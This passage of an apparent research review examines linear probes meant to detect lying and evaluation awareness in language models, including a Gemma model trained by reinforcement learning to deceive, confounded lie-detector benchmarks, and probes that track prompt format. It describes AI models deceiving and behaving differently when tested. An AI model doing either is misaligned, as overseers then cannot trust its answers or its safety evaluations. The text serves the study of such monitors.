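Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it answered every evaluated rival trial falsely. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so it may have tracked that answer, not truth, from the start. If so, its low AUROC for truth doesn't show that the model had hidden what it knew.

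Jayabahu trained probes on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, and they reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out rival trials. These probes had about 700 training examples instead of 350, including labelled rival trials, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. The result does show that a linear probe could still decode the bit while the model was giving the wrong answer.

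The new probe also could not have computed the truth from the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. It would have had to reverse the answer for rivals but not for allies, which requires multiplying the two inputs, and a linear probe can't do that. Linear probes could not turn "mine" into "black" in Othello for the same reason.

It is hard to predict which label an ambiguous probe will follow. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Small changes in the training data can also matter. Jayabahu tried 14 system prompts on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B and trained a new probe for each. Their AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained once, on a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same activations. For one prompt, the new probe scored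 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials.

### Stress tests for lie detectors

Deception probes are usually trained on less tidy data, in which more properties coincide with honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probe designs from earlier work, one of them in two versions. The researchers asked three language models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant.

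At first, each false answer followed a character's system prompt and each true answer followed the ordinary assistant's, so the system prompt alone predicted the label perfectly. To remove this confound, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt. They also built datasets in which true answers always differed from false ones in some other respect. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable. In the compliance test, the prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks that instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

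These are AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
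| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. The exception scored 0.956 but ranked answers in reverse on some of the other tests. On the compliance test, true answers never followed the formatting instruction and false answers always did, so an AUROC of 0.032 for truth is an AUROC of 0.968 for compliance. A score this far below 0.5 is strong evidence that the probe responds to compliance or something closely related to it.

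The new probe is also a linear classifier, so most of the improvement probably comes from its training data, which includes questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. In those examples, the true answer is unlikely and goes against the system prompt. The probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The test with characters is more independent of the training data, although its true answers are also unlikely and go against the system prompt.

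Removing the known confounds may not be enough. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests, including one for what a character privately believes, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than the tested confounds caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

### The instruction pair as the label

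Many deception probes use the statements-after-an-instruction design in the table. Each factual statement appears twice in the training data, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement. Since nothing else differs between the two versions, the instruction pair determines what the probe detects.

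Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of instruction pair matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, factual dataset, layer and method of choosing tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the factual dataset 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on how varied the options were, so a narrower set of instructions would have explained a smaller share. Still, two researchers building deception probes could get very different results just because they worded the instructions differently.

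Across ten deception datasets, a probe using the standard pair of instructions ("Pretend you are an honest person" and "Pretend you are a deceptive person") had an average AUROC of 0.689. The pair that did best on separate validation data reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues picked these pairs by their scores on the same test data, so part of the gain may be luck. The largest improvement, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset where the model is pressured to deny facts it knows.

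Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and that developers should choose a probe for the kind of deception they fear most. The evidence that kinds of deception differ is good, but the evidence that the probes detect intention is weaker. A true statement complies with the honest instruction and violates the deceptive one, so honesty and compliance may coincide in the training data. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, which hides part of this difference because the model may not yet have reached the word that makes the statement true. Still, the low compliance score for this design in the previous table makes the explanation plausible.

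### Evaluation or benchmark format

Some language models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, safety tests become misleading, so several groups have trained probes to detect this awareness. They usually compare benchmark questions with real users' requests, but unlike real requests, benchmark questions are often multiple-choice.

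Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a 2×2 design to separate evaluation context from prompt format. The first two groups were benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The third was user requests that another language model had rewritten in benchmark format, for example by adding four answer options. The fourth was opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, which stood in for conversational evaluations. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests and trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

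The standard probe learned from only the first two groups, while the paired probe learned from all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each classified as evaluations at layer 24:

| Prompts | Correct class | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
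| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was right more than 99% of the time on the two groups it was trained to separate, but its accuracy averaged over all four groups was 51%, which is what a probe that only detects format would get. The other layers gave almost the same results. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

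The geometry of the four groups explains why this can happen. Let $c$ be $+1$ for evaluation and $-1$ for deployment, and let $f$ be $+1$ for benchmark format and $-1$ for casual format. Suppose the average activation in each group is

$$m + c\,u + f\,v$$

where $u$ is the shift due to context and $v$ the shift due to format. The standard training data contain only groups with $c = f$, so the difference between the two class averages is $2(u+v)$. A probe that uses this direction gives a user request in benchmark format the score

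$$(u+v)\cdot(v-u) = \lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2$$

relative to the midpoint. It therefore classifies the request as an evaluation whenever format moves the activations further than context does. As with CCS, the more prominent feature wins. If all four groups are equally large, the format terms cancel, and the difference between the class averages is $2u$.

Logistic regression doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it has the same ambiguity when $c$ and $f$ always agree. Crossing the two features removes the ambiguity, which is why the paired probe could stop relying on format.

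It is less clear whether the paired probe learned to recognise evaluations. Each group of prompts comes from its own source, and the probe was tested on prompts from the same four sources it was trained on, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. Its score of 100% on opening lines from a dialogue benchmark is suspicious, because these lines are ordinary conversation with no obvious sign of a test. The probe also classified none of the 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations.

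Devbunova tested only one model and acknowledges that some of the data are proxies. The study gives strong evidence that the standard probe confused format with evaluation in this model, but only weak evidence that the paired probe detects evaluation in general.

### Later results on evaluation awareness

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that a similar problem affects studies that compare evaluation awareness across models. The direction in these studies is the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that don't. Two of the studies had disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six of deployment, and combined them with identical tasks.

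Across the 36 combinations, the correlation between model size and score in the Qwen2.5 family ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 and negative for 15, so the choice of wording could produce either published conclusion. A correlation across only four models is normally very unstable, but Noël obtained similar slopes for the same wording from separate halves of the test items. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The percentages varied in two other model families, but the correlation's sign still depended on the wording.

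The score in these studies is the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ across layers, which allows a free choice of sign, as in CCS, and of layer. Noël measured how much these choices can raise the score by randomly swapping which prompt in each contrasting pair counted as the evaluation. The resulting directions have no consistent connection with evaluation, yet their scores reached 70–116% of the published values in one of the studies. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while these directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts.

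The test set used in these studies, 400 items from a benchmark of situational awareness, also has a wording confound. A classifier that only counts words separates its two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of the same items, even when the rewriting made the models' own judgements much worse. This result doesn't show that the probes detect evaluation, because paraphrases can preserve many differences in vocabulary and layout.

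Prompt format distorts models' explicit judgements as well as probe results. Nayan and colleagues also used Devbunova's four groups, but asked models to judge the prompts instead of running probes. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, mainly because it classified benchmark-format prompts as evaluations whatever their origin.

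Adding an evaluation direction to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while adding random directions did not have this effect. The model apparently uses something represented along the evaluation direction, but that could be the format of the prompt, since a model may well respond differently to exam questions and chat.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. On six models, probes at the best layer separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did not explain the result. But the conversations and the benchmark differ in much more than whether someone is evaluating the model.

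The probe scores hardly correlated with whether the models mentioned being tested. The strongest rank correlation was below 0.19, and random directions did about as well in most models. However, the low correlations are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they appear, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such mention, which limits how high the correlation can be. Even if a probe ranked every response that mentions a test above all the others, the correlation would be only about 0.41 when 6% of responses mention one, and about 0.07 for the model that mentioned one in 0.17% of its responses.

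### Building a dataset that can decide

Claims about the supervised probes in this section need to be tested on a dataset in which the intended property and its rival vary independently, so that a probe can't do well on one by detecting the other. More shuffles would not make the claims any safer, because nearly all of these probes already beat chance easily on data like their training data.

To test whether her truth probe follows truth or compliance, the researcher can toss a coin for each of her 500 statements to decide whether the prompt asks for a true or false answer. Truth and compliance are then unrelated apart from chance, and their correlation will usually be within 0.09 of zero. Or she can balance the groups exactly, with 125 statements for each combination of truth and compliance. She should report the score for each combination, because an average can hide a complete failure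 in one of them.

Balancing several rival features in this way quickly leaves few statements in each combination. Adding answer likelihood and a character's beliefs gives 16 combinations, with about 31 statements in each. Random assignment avoids the need to fill every combination equally, but it only works for features she can set herself, such as the instruction. Answer likelihood depends on the model, so she has to measure it.

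The source of the data should vary too. If evaluations and deployment prompts each come from several sources in both formats, she can train on some sources and test on the others. A probe that only detects one dialogue benchmark would then fail on another. This would extend Devbunova's design, and it can catch confounds that nobody has identified, as long as they differ between sources.

Developers who want to catch a model lying rarely have labelled examples of its real lies, so researchers create substitutes by training models to answer falsely or giving them characters to play. A probe that works on these substitutes may fail on deception that arises in some other way. Good substitutes can also be hard to make. When Jayabahu changed the game so that models had to infer the secret bit instead of reading it in the prompt, none of them reliably deceived rivals.
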